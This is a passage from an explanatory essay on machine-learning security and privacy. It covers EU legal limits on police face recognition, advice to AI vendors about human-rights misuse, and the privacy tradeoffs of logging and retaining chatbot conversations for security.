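A well-meaning attacker can often get what they want through the law. The GDPR lets people ask a company whether it holds their photograph, and the answer is better evidence than a membership test. From December 2027, the AI Act will also forbid police in the EU to run untargeted searches for faces in recorded video, with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. Under the same rules, police won't be able to act against someone based only on a match, and they will have to record each search. These rules protect people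 who don't know about adversarial glasses, and better software doesn't make them obsolete.

Legal rights are of little use when the government is the threat and controls the courts. People in that position may have only an unreliable tool to protect them, and a false sense of safety could put them in prison. Albert and colleagues therefore address most of their advice to companies that sell machine learning systems. They want these companies to investigate how customers will use a system, turn away governments with poor human rights records, and refuse to strengthen a system against protesters. They concede that similar voluntary promises have done little to stop the abuse of commercial spyware.

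### Security measures that intrude

Albert and colleagues suggest requiring systems to log how customers use them and what attacks occur, so that abuse can be detected. This safeguard can easily become a threat if the customer is a surveillance state that can read the log, because the record of attacks also identifies people who tried to avoid being watched.

Ordinary companies also face a conflict between security and privacy, though a milder one. Query records help investigators trace an attack, and identifying users makes it harder to copy a model through thousands of fake accounts. But people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and violent partners, and some would not ask if they had to show a passport. Even opting out of a system can require identification. When Albert and colleagues wrote, Clearview AI, which identifies faces from pictures collected online, required people to send a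 picture of their government ID to opt out.

A company may also lose control over how long it keeps a log. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations as evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, and OpenAI had to keep storing new ones until September.

Under the GDPR, a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose. Security is a valid purpose, but how long it justifies keeping data depends on the system. A bank already knows who its loan applicants are, and it may need their full applications for years to trace a backdoor. A chatbot company has less reason to keep every conversation under a real name. It could delete most conversations after a few weeks, keep those that its filters flag, store names separately, and require staff to record a reason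 before linking a name to a conversation. Some investigations would then miss an attacker who worked slowly, because the earlier conversations would be gone.
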